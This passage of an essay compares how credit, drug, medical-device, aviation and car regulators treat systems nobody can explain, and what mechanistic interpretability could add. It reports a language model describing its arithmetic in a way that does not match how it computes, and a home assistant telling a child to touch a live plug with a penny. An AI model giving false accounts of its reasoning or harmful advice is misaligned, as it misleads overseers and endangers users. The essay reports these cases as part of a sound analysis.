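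The ruling works like an explanation mandate, since an office that cannot explain the system may not rely on it alone. It doesn't clearly ban neural networks. Developers usually fix a network's weights after training, so the network doesn't revise its own rules while in use, and an office could test and approve each new version. The office would still have to explain the result in detail, and the ruling does not settle whether a ranking of the most influential inputs is detailed enough. An office can avoid these conditions by having an official take a real part in the decision. The ruling does not cover the private lender.

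### American reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to tell a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or that she may ask for them. A lender can't simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

Regulation B's official commentary requires lenders to give their actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how those reasons relate to repaying a loan. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, and can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. More than four reasons are unlikely to help her, according to the commentary. In this case the letter might list only "recent missed payments" and "level of debt", without telling her that fixing either would have been enough.

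The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons, such as comparing the points an applicant earned on each factor with the average for people who barely passed. This works for an old-fashioned scorecard that awards, say, 40 points for a clean payment record. A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so lenders use post-hoc methods to estimate each factor's contribution.

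The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders who use post-hoc methods must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, and a circular only gives its reading of the law. But a change in guidance doesn't remove the duty to state the real reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation. A lender that can't work out why its network refused someone therefore still has a legal problem, although it can solve it without identifying any of the network's circuits.

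Bank supervisors also care about explanations, because a bank that misjudges its loans may fail. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that for more than a decade shaped how American banks handled models. They told banks to have independent staff challenge each model, compare its predictions with what happened, and examine whether its design and theory were sound. The last check is hard to do on a neural network, because nobody chose a theory for it.

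Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong (2025) examined this difficulty for the Bank for International Settlements in *Managing explanations*. They found that supervisors' general rules on models often only imply a need for explainability, and that banks may struggle to meet these rules with complex AI. They also warned that post-hoc methods can be inaccurate and unstable. But they suggested that supervisors might accept less explainability in return for better performance, as long as banks manage the risks properly, and did not conclude that supervisors should demand a full account of the mechanism.

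### What a circuit diagram would add

Suppose the refused applicant also receives a circuit diagram showing a unit in the second layer that lowers the score sharply only when an applicant has both high debts and missed payments.

The lender's table already showed her that either change would have saved her application. The diagram would also show her why. The lender made the table by running the scorer four times, without knowing how it works inside, and could check for overlooked reasons the same way. With 20 inputs, changing each one takes 20 runs and changing every pair takes 190, which a computer can finish in well under a second.

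A regulator would gain more, because the table describes only one woman's application, while a correct diagram would show that the same interaction affects every applicant. If the unit in the second layer also responded to frequent changes of address, the regulator could ask whether the scorer was penalising young renters, including those who had not complained.

Evidence from inside the model would be more valuable if the lender replaced its small scorer with a language model that reads bank statements and covering letters. Such a model has no list of 20 inputs to vary, and a turn of phrase might affect the result, so rerunning altered applications covers much less of what could matter. However, researchers can explain only a fraction of the decisions such models make.

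### The double-standard argument

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that an algorithm that replaces a human decision-maker should provide the same kind of justification a person would. A loan officer who refuses an applicant is expected to cite considerations such as missed payments or high debts, but not to explain what happened in their brain. These justifications are useful even though human thinking is largely opaque, including to the person doing it. According to the paper, demanding an account of an algorithm's "architectural innards" would set a higher standard for machines than for people, and might keep useful systems out of service.

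The claim about human opacity has good support. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons. Loan officers are presumably also unaware of some influences on their decisions.

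But this doesn't show that the human standard is a good one. If officers' reasons are often wrong, a regulator might want better evidence about officers too. A regulator can inspect a network's units, and it would be odd to ignore that information just because nobody can collect the same kind about people.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard under which algorithms should, in some situations, be more transparent than humans. They apply this to automated transport. One reason to agree is that people already know a lot about how other people fail. A tired driver brakes late, but is unlikely to mistake a lorry for the sky. A network can make errors that no human would make, as when CLIP misclassified an apple because of a paper label. Stated reasons are a safer guide to behaviour when they come from a mind like the listener's, because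 the listener can infer what was left out.

A single faulty credit-scoring model could also lead dozens of banks to wrongly refuse applicants on the same day, while a prejudiced loan officer might wrongly refuse a few hundred people over a career.

A network is easier to test than a person, however. The lender can run its scorer a million times and change only the applicant's surname, but it can't make a loan officer forget a case and decide it afresh. Regulators could therefore reasonably ask for more testing of a network and not require an explanation of its internal workings. They treat pilots in much the same way, requiring simulator sessions and medical checks but not an explanation of how a pilot's brain works.

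The double-standard argument is convincing for deciding what to put in a refusal letter. It is less convincing when an engineer wants to predict what a system will do in untested conditions, because a list of considerations has never helped much with such predictions, even about humans.

### Explanations as something people are owed

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that the lender would owe the applicant an explanation even if its scorer were accurate, fair and thoroughly tested. Her argument starts from the power institutions have over people who can't easily avoid them. A person who needs work, credit or benefits has an interest in what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent her own interests to those who decide and to pursue them within the institution. She must know which facts will count so that she can plan ahead,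 and later which facts did count, and whether they should have, so that she can object. Accuracy can't replace this knowledge, because a correct decision that she doesn't understand doesn't help her plan her next application.

Requiring explanations could harm some people, such as good borrowers whom a less accurate but explainable scorer would refuse. Applicants who know the rules may also game them, for instance by closing an account just before they apply. These drawbacks may outweigh the right to an explanation in some cases, but a small gain in accuracy does not seem to justify leaving millions of people unable to contest decisions about them.

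Vredenburgh's right to explanation covers both the rules that led to a decision and the justification for them. A circuit diagram gives the rules in far more detail than an applicant can use, and it doesn't give the justification. It can't show that it is fair to hold two missed payments against someone who was in hospital at the time. A person at the lender has to defend that policy. Her argument is therefore a reason to keep some systems out of decisions about individuals when nobody can state the rules they follow, but it gives little support to a law that requires circuit diagrams.

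### When the stated reasons are false

All these duties rest on the assumption that the reasons in the letter are the real ones. That assumption is riskier when a lender uses a language model, because the lender might just ask the model why it declined an application. The answer would be fluent but might have little to do with how the model reached its decision.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds 36 and 59 doesn't match how it actually adds them. One set of features estimates the sum, another computes its last digit, 5, and combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It presumably learned to describe addition from human texts and learned to do addition separately.

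Zerilli and colleagues could answer that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave false explanations for their choices. But the Court of Justice requires an explanation to give the principles "actually applied", and Regulation B requires the actual reasons. A false explanation therefore breaks both rules, though the applicant cannot tell from the letter that it is false.

The lender or a regulator can catch some false reasons without looking inside the model. If the letter gives missed payments as the reason, they can delete the missed payments, rerun the application and see whether the score rises. Reasons omitted from the letter are much harder to catch. The missed payments may have mattered, but the model may also have marked the applicant down for something in her covering letter that suggested she was pregnant. An auditor who didn't think of pregnancy would not test for it. Someone who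 could read the model's internal activity might notice a feature representing pregnancy without having guessed it, provided that researchers had already found and correctly labelled that feature.

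## How drugs, medical devices, aircraft and cars are approved

A company can sell a medicine without knowing how it works if trials show it does more good than harm. Opponents of requiring explanations often point this out, and they are right about drugs. Aircraft support their case less well, because aviation authorities expect the maker to account for every line of safety-critical software. The requirements for cars fall somewhere between those for drugs and aircraft.

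### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. The company had not tested the drug on pregnant animals. It withdrew thalidomide from the German market in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to the births of many babies with shortened or missing limbs. Most estimates put the number of children harmed worldwide at 10,000 or more, and many of them died in infancy.

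Few babies in the United States were affected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. She didn't know how the drug worked, and for most of that time she had no reports of birth defects. The law gave her less power than a reviewer has today. Makers had to show that a drug was safe but not that it was effective, and an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. The American company had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births in the country.

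In October 1962, Congress changed the law to require drug makers to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug was effective and to get FDA approval before selling it. Congress did not require them to explain how the drug worked.

### What the trials establish

A drug company first tests a new compound on animals. In phase I trials, it gives the compound to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to look for basic toxicity. Phase II trials include up to several hundred patients, and phase III trials typically include between 300 and 3,000. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this *approval regulation*. The regulator requires the company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage or sell the product.

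Phase III trials usually supply the main evidence that a drug works, and they don't require an explanation of how it works. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 1,000 patients to a new drug and 1,000 to a placebo, and 220 recover in the first group and 150 in the second. Random assignment makes the groups alike in age, severity and everything else, apart from chance differences. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 10,000 such trials, so the drug very probably helped.

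The regulator also needs to trust that the company ran the trials properly and didn't hide any that went badly. Carpenter and Ezell note that a company must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people, so the regulator knows that the trials exist. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, which gives even a rich company a strong reason to stay on good terms with the people who will judge its next application. Reviewers also know roughly where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades working out how to measure the damage.

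Trials are much worse at finding rare harms. If a side effect strikes a fraction p of patients, the chance that n patients all escape it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a side effect doesn't occur in a trial of n people, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. A trial in which 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the trial has about a one-in-four chance of including any cases. At that rate, about 100 people will suffer liver failure once a million have taken the drug.

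The FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval because trials can miss rare side effects. *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, a 1985 rule, covers the reports that companies must make about harms in patients. A company now has 15 days to report a harm that is both serious and unexpected. The agency can also order further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. Approval regulation still accepts that some patients will be harmed or killed by a drug's rare side effects before anyone knows about them.

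### When the label admits that nobody knows

American rules require companies to address how a drug works, but only on its label. The Federal Register's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) introduced subsection 12.1, "Mechanism of action". In it, the company must summarise what is established about how the drug acts in humans, at levels from the receptor to the whole body. If the mechanism is unknown, the subsection "must contain a statement about the lack of information". The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still listed the heading in June 2026. It also contains a parallel rule that requires the same statement on the labels of older drugs.

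A company that doesn't know how its drug works can say so on the label, but it can't offer a guess instead. The FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) warns that speculation about untested mechanisms may mislead doctors, and tells companies to leave it out. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to disclose when they don't know how a network produces its behaviour, and they could comply with it today.

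These admissions are not very common. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, sorted new drugs by mechanism and classed 49 of the 583 that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023 (about 8%) as "unclear". For the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the figure was 12 of 424 (about 3%). Much of the difference comes from drugs that only the FDA approved, which account for 32 of its 49. The "unclear" category is also broader than drugs with no known target, because researchers may know which protein a drug binds to and still not know why this makes patients better.

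Over 90% of new drugs have a known mechanism, and supporters of an explanation mandate could fairly cite this figure. But the standard for "known" is modest. The largest group in Lau and Seifert's count is enzyme inhibitors, and a label may give little more than which enzyme the drug blocks and what that enzyme does. It need not include the reason some patients respond and others don't. A comparable description of the circuit in GPT-2 small would name only one of its 26 attention heads.

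How a drug works can remain unclear for decades. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a 2021 review, gives the example of metformin, a widely used diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s and whose action is still unclear. According to the review, the FDA doesn't require a known mechanism, but a company with a well-understood drug may be able to shorten or skip phase II. Some drugs start out unexplained because researchers find them by testing many compounds on cells or animals, keeping the ones that help, and looking for the reason afterwards. That search may still be going on during clinical trials, according to *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* (2016).

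### What the mechanism of thalidomide would have added

In 2010 a Japanese team led by Hiroshi Handa reported that thalidomide binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells choose which other proteins to destroy. In 2018 two groups found that the drug makes cereblon target SALL4, a protein that embryos need to form limbs. So researchers identified the drug's main target 48 years after Congress changed the law, and found a likely link to the limb defects eight years later.

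If Congress had required an explanation of how each drug works in 1962, the rule would have kept both thalidomide and aspirin off the market. Doctors had used aspirin since 1899, but nobody could explain how it worked until the 1970s. Testing on pregnant animals would have been a much easier way to stop thalidomide, although the choice of animal mattered. Rabbits show the characteristic defects, while rats and mice are far less sensitive, partly because their versions of the proteins cereblon and SALL4 differ slightly from the human ones. A company that had tested it only on rats might have concluded that the drug was safe.

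That last point is the best argument in the case for mechanistic knowledge, since someone who had known about cereblon could have picked the right animal. But long before regulators knew the reason, they came to expect tests on two species, usually a rodent and a rabbit, which was a workable solution.

The FDA eventually approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy. Cereblon's role was still unknown, so doctors couldn't say how the drug caused harm, but they knew what harm it did and at what stage of pregnancy. Patients therefore had to enrol in a programme that required contraception and regular pregnancy tests.

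Understanding only part of a mechanism can also mislead people. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that patients with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats by acting on the heart's electrical signals. Many doctors therefore expected the drugs to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed irregular beats, but only a trial could have shown that they also made patients more likely to die. A regulator could make the same mistake by relying on an accurate account of one circuit to predict how a whole network will behave.

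### AI in medical devices

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, many of which analyse scans. Most never went through anything like a phase III trial. A maker can usually use the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended what an application for an AI device should include. The maker of a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, for example, would describe the network, its inputs and outputs, and where the training scans came from. The maker would test the program on separate scans, preferably from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and report how many collapsed lungs it missed, with separate figures for men and women, age groups and types of scanner. The application would also explain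 how the maker planned to monitor the program in use. In the draft, the FDA does not ask for an account of what the network's units compute.

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a software company may want to retrain its network every few months. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, describes how it will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. The maker of the X-ray program might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it still finds at least 92% of collapsed lungs in a test set the developers have never used. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application, but a change that isn't in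 the plan may need one.

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors isn't a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that suggests a dose may therefore escape FDA review if it shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion, but a neural network that gives no reviewable basis probably won't. This gives makers a choice between making the advice checkable and submitting the product to the FDA. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses images, so the X-ray program couldn't use it.

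Testing of medical AI is often weak. Eric Wu and colleagues examined public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020. They reported in 2021 that 126 had undergone only retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals had already collected. For 93 devices, the summaries did not report testing at more than one site. Requiring AI to pass the same tests as drugs would demand considerably more than most medical AI has faced.

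### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for judging systems by their accuracy in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why, citing aspirin and lithium. Theories of disease have also led doctors to confidently give harmful treatments. London therefore wants regulators to check a system's accuracy and reliability for a clearly defined use, and not to reject it merely because nobody can explain it.

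Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam added a more practical objection in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). Many programs that read X-rays explain each result with a heat map, which colours the areas that influenced it most. If the map highlights part of a lung, a doctor will tend to assume that the network responded to what the doctor would have noticed there, but it might have responded to something quite different in the same spot. Ghassemi and her co-authors think thorough validation protects patients better than explanations of individual results, although they still consider explanation methods useful when developers audit a whole model.

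An experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in 2023, gives some support to their doubts. The researchers asked 457 American clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanatory heat maps. When the researchers deliberately biased the model, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. So the heat maps did little to help clinicians notice that the model was wrong.

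Heat maps are post-hoc explanations, though, and these results don't show that a correct mechanistic explanation would be equally useless, especially to an engineer with more time than a hospital doctor. The hardest case for London's position involves a model whose rules people could read. In the 1990s, researchers built several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that one of these models had learned that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Some of them might have died if a hospital had used the rule to send them home.

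The team decided not to use the most accurate model in that project, a neural network, because it had presumably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. More testing on the old records wouldn't have helped, because asthma looked protective in those records. A randomised trial could have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after some patients had died. The researchers caught it earlier by reading the rules of the simpler model, without needing a mechanistic explanation of the neural network.

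Mechanistic explanations have so far played little part in this debate. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) says that medical AI makes little use of mechanistic findings because the people who would rely on them have no way to certify that they are valid.

### Why aircraft software needs an understood design

Aviation authorities want any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one failure in a billion hours of flight. They can't establish this by testing, because by the 3/n formula they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 340 years. Regulators therefore have to rely on other evidence, which for software is mainly how engineers design and check it.

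The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and is accepted by authorities in both the United States and Europe. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A, where a failure would probably cause a fatal crash, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives and level E none.

At the upper levels, engineers must trace every requirement down to code. For example, the top requirement for an airliner's landing-gear warning might be that a horn sounds if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its wheels up. Engineers break this into more detailed requirements, such as how often the computer reads the altitude and what it does if the reading is missing. Programmers then write code for each requirement, and testers write tests for it. The company must also be able to show an inspector which requirement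 any line of code serves, and must remove or specially justify any line that serves none.

For level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. The horn depends on two conditions, so it needs three tests:

| Below 1,000 feet | Wheels up | Horn |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sounds |
| No | Yes | Silent |
| Yes | No | Silent |

The first two rows differ only in altitude, and the first and third differ only in the position of the wheels, so together they show that each condition affects the decision. This works because a programmer wrote the conditions into the code. If the code contained an unintended third condition, the testers would find that their three tests didn't fully exercise the decision.

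A neural network breaks this chain in the middle. For a network that looks for a runway in images from a camera on the aircraft's nose, engineers can write the top requirement and trace it to the program that runs the network. But that program only multiplies and adds numbers in a loop, and a single image can exercise practically every line of it. Testers could therefore reach almost complete coverage quickly while learning hardly anything about the network. Its ability to detect runways is in its weights, and engineers can't say which requirement a particular weight serves, because training set it.

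The right kind of explanation would restore the chain between requirements and the parts of the network. If researchers could show that one group of units detects parallel edges and another detects runway markings, engineers could write a requirement for each group and test it. This is probably the strongest precedent for a mandate, but the standard is high. A circuit that recovers 87% of a behaviour would leave much of the network without a requirement.

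Tracing every line of code to a requirement doesn't make a design safe if the requirement is wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software did what its designers intended, but it relied on one sensor at a time, and they had misjudged how pilots would react if that sensor failed. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

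### What EASA and the FAA propose for neural networks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards a replacement, which it calls *learning assurance*. Engineers can't trace requirements to a neural network's weights, so EASA would have them trace requirements to the data instead. It published its most detailed guidance in March 2024.

The makers of the runway detector would first define the conditions in which it may operate, such as daylight, at least 5 kilometres of visibility and paved runways. They would then show that their pictures adequately cover those conditions. Four kinds of weather, three positions of the sun, five distances and two runway surfaces make 120 combinations, so they would need 60,000 pictures to have 500 of each. Engineers would check that the labels are right, keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures, and verify that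 the network still performs as expected when running on the aircraft's computer. They would also need a way to detect when the aircraft leaves the permitted conditions.

EASA asks for explanations suited to the people who need them. Pilots need to know enough about an output to decide what to do with it, while engineers and accident investigators need to know more. The applicant has to identify these needs and choose suitable methods, but does not have to give a complete account of the mechanism.

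Learning assurance alone can't produce anything like the old level of confidence. Even if the detector got all 60,000 test pictures right, the 3/n formula would only rule out error rates above about 1 in 20,000 pictures, and a camera takes 20,000 pictures in a few minutes. Partly for this reason, EASA is starting with systems that assist people or work alongside them. The 2024 guidance doesn't cover systems that act without human supervision. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal rules along the same lines.

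The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been less specific. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. It proposes to begin with lower-risk uses and build up experience. It also tells engineers to avoid language that personifies AI, because people may otherwise lose sight of who is responsible for it.

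Engineers can also use a network they don't understand by putting it under the control of software they do understand. A network could steer an aircraft along a taxiway while a short, conventional program compares the aircraft's position with a map and applies the brakes if it strays more than two metres from the centre line. Engineers can certify the short program in the usual way. This only works if dangerous outputs are easy to define and there is always something safe to do instead. Stopping is a safe option on a taxiway, for example, but not when an aircraft is about to touch down.

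For small networks, a mathematical proof can sometimes establish what a network will do without anyone understanding how it works. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, used a table of advice that took up about 2 gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 networks with 300 units each. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that certain statements about these networks were true for every input within a given range. One was that a network would never prefer the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Such a proof covers more cases than any test could, although engineers still can't say what any single unit does.

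Proving that a neural network has a given property doesn't scale well. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) notes that even proving that a large language model always starts a sentence with a capital letter belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Someone also has to state the property precisely, which is easier for "clear of conflict" than for "gives sensible medical advice".

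### Crash tests and automated driving

Car safety rules are mostly performance standards. The American standard for frontal crashes, FMVSS 208, limits the readings from sensors in crash dummies when a car hits a barrier at up to 35 mph (56 km/h). The chest of an average-sized male dummy, for example, may compress by no more than 63 millimetres. Makers can choose how to meet these limits. In the United States, makers certify their own cars, and the government checks some of them later and can force a recall. In Europe and many other places, an authority has to approve each type of car before anyone can sell it.

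Stanovsky and colleagues hold that crash tests work only because a causal theory lies behind them. They say that a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will also protect them at any lower speed. That is usually true, but airbags were an exception. In the 1990s, makers fitted American cars with airbags powerful enough to protect an unbelted adult dummy at 30 mph. In slower crashes, the same airbags killed children and small adults who were sitting too close, and the deaths eventually came to more than 290. Regulators let makers weaken the airbags, and in 2000 added tests with smaller dummies, some of them right up against the dashboard. Everyone involved had understood how an airbag works, but the earlier tests had not covered small passengers sitting close to one.

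A crash test says nothing about how a car drives, so automated driving needed new rules. UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and since 2023 up to 130. One of its requirements deals with a slower car that cuts in ahead. The system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, when the other car crosses into the lane, is more than

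v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and 6 is a firm rate of braking in metres per second squared. A car braking at that rate gets v² ÷ (2 × 6) metres closer to the other car before their speeds match. Without braking, it would close that distance in v ÷ (2 × 6) seconds. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the system to react. If an automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car is doing 40, v is about 5.6 and the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. The rule is the same whether a neural network or ordinary code applies the brakes.

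Under Regulation 157, the system must pass tests, and the maker must also show the authority its safety concept, which describes how the system is built, what could go wrong and how the design deals with it. Inspectors then check the concept on a test track and on public roads. The maker can describe the neural network that processes camera images as one component, giving its inputs, outputs and failure rates without explaining what happens inside it.

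In January 2026 a UN working party agreed the text of a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The maker has to submit one, let the authority audit how it manages safety, pass tests, and report on how the vehicles behave once they are on the road. The regulation lets the maker decide how much of the argument rests on knowledge of a network's internals.

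### Which comparison fits

Existing approval practices offer precedents for both sides of the debate. The FDA approves some drugs even when nobody can explain how they work, while aviation authorities have for decades refused software that engineers can't trace line by line.

The difference comes partly from tradition and partly from what is being approved. The FDA could not reasonably require a design for the human body, because nobody designed it, whereas flight software had always been written by people who could explain the purpose of each line. A neural network falls between the two, because people choose how to train it but not the mechanism that results. In this respect it is more like a drug found by testing thousands of compounds than like autopilot software.

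The required failure rate matters more, however. A trial can show whether a drug helps 22% of patients or 15%, and the lender can likewise check its scorer's predictions by waiting to see which of 10,000 borrowers repay. But if a network must not fail more than once in a billion hours, no feasible amount of testing will show that it meets the standard, so engineers need a design they understand, a proof, or a simpler system that can take over.

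Regulators also tend to attach conditions when they approve something they don't understand. Thalidomide returned to the market with compulsory pregnancy tests, and EASA would restrict the runway detector to certain weather and keep a pilot in charge. A lender that defends an unexplained credit-scoring model by comparing it to aspirin should expect similar conditions. It would have to test the model on each kind of applicant before using it on them, and report the harm when it refused creditworthy borrowers.

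## Whether tests can vouch for untested behaviour

A regulator who approves a network because it passed tests assumes that it will do about as well in untested cases. In January 2025, Stanovsky and colleagues argued that nobody has a sound basis for this assumption when the system uses deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots. If they are right, the product-safety approach can't rely on testing, its main tool.

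They start from the claim that a test is evidence about untested cases only if a causal theory connects the two. For crash tests, that theory is the physics of force and acceleration. They think drug trials depend on theory too. Doctors set many doses at a fixed amount per kilogram of body weight, on the hypothesis that weight affects how strongly a drug acts. A trial on people who weigh 60 kilograms is therefore a guide to later patients of that weight. The theory doesn't have to be complete, as long as it is the best science currently has.

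They then claim that deep learning has no such theory. Training lets a network use any correlation that improves its answers, and nobody knows which ones it uses. They conclude that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to measure models, can't do for AI what crash tests do for cars.

### The toy and the word "help"

Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that runs on a chatbot. A regulator tests whether it refuses dangerous requests by giving it six prompts. The three dangerous prompts ask for help with building a bomb, with a play about bomb-building and with a recipe for "explosive bomb cakes". The other three are harmless questions about a tent, a school play and a chocolate cake. The toy responds correctly to all six. But the word "help" appears in every dangerous prompt and in none of the harmless ones, so the toy may be refusing prompts only because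 they contain that word. If so, it will answer the request "provide instructions for building a bomb".

The word "bomb" also appears only in the dangerous requests. A toy that refused only requests containing that word would pass too, but it might explain how to make gunpowder. The six results can't show whether the toy follows one of these rules or the one the regulator wanted.

Real networks have learned equally silly rules. Stanovsky and colleagues cite models that answered "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a", and others that treated the word "cat" as a sign that one text contradicted another. They also mention a home assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a live plug with a penny when she asked for a challenge.

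The toy example proves less than Stanovsky and colleagues claim. A toy that refuses every request containing "help" will also refuse to help with homework, and a regulator who let a few children play with it would soon notice. The six requests were a bad test because somebody wrote them to fit a pattern. The researchers go further and say that nobody can know whether a benchmark indicates future behaviour, "regardless of its size", but this is wrong for one kind of test.

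### What a random sample can show

A pollster can estimate how a country will vote without a theory of why people vote as they do, as long as every voter has the same chance of being sampled. A regulator can test the toy the same way, by collecting real requests from children, drawing 10,000 at random and checking every response.

Suppose the toy handles all 10,000 properly. The 3/n formula for a drug's side effects then applies to the toy's mistakes too. It comes from asking how large the failure rate p could be before n clean tests in a row became a 1-in-20 event:

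(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So p is about 3/n, and the regulator can be 95% confident that the toy mishandles fewer than 3 requests in 10,000. The calculation doesn't depend on how the toy works, so it would be the same for a neural network or a list of rules.

So a causal theory isn't the only thing that can connect a test to untested cases. But the limit is weak for a product that millions of people use. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a chatbot that answers a billion requests would fail 300,000 times. Lowering the limit to 1,000 failures would take 3 million clean tests, and somebody would have to judge each response. For a lender with 20,000 applications a year, the original 10,000 tests would rule out more than about six mishandled applications a year, a limit that a regulator might well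 accept.

A limit on the total failure rate also doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose the loan scorer wrongly refuses everyone from a group that makes up 1 in 10,000 applicants. A random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and the scorer could pass with a perfect record. The regulator could test the group separately, but only if it thought to do so.

### When the sample no longer matches the uses

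The 3/n limit holds only if the test cases are a random sample from the population the network will be used on. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the population tested and the population the network is used on. If the lender tests its scorer on applications from prosperous years and a recession follows, missed payments may indicate something different about an applicant, and the old limit doesn't apply to the new applicants.

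Even small shifts in the data can make a network less accurate. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built a new set of test pictures for image-recognition networks, following the original method as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but networks that had done better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones. The old test was therefore a good guide to which network to choose, though it understated how often that network would be wrong on new pictures. It was this useful even though nobody had a causal theory of the networks, which is more than Stanovsky and colleagues allow.

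Stanovsky and colleagues argue that even if a benchmark mirrors real use, developers will change their models until one passes, and that model may have passed through luck or by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. A short test is easier to pass by luck. A toy that accepts or refuses at random has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six requests right, so a company that tries 64 such toys has a better than 60% chance that at least one passes. Recht and colleagues looked for this effect after researchers had reused the same pictures for years, and concluded that it did not explain the drop in accuracy on new pictures, which seemed to be slightly harder. The risk is greater for language models, because published test questions can end up in the text they train on. A regulator can avoid much of the problem by drawing fresh questions, keeping them secret and using them once.

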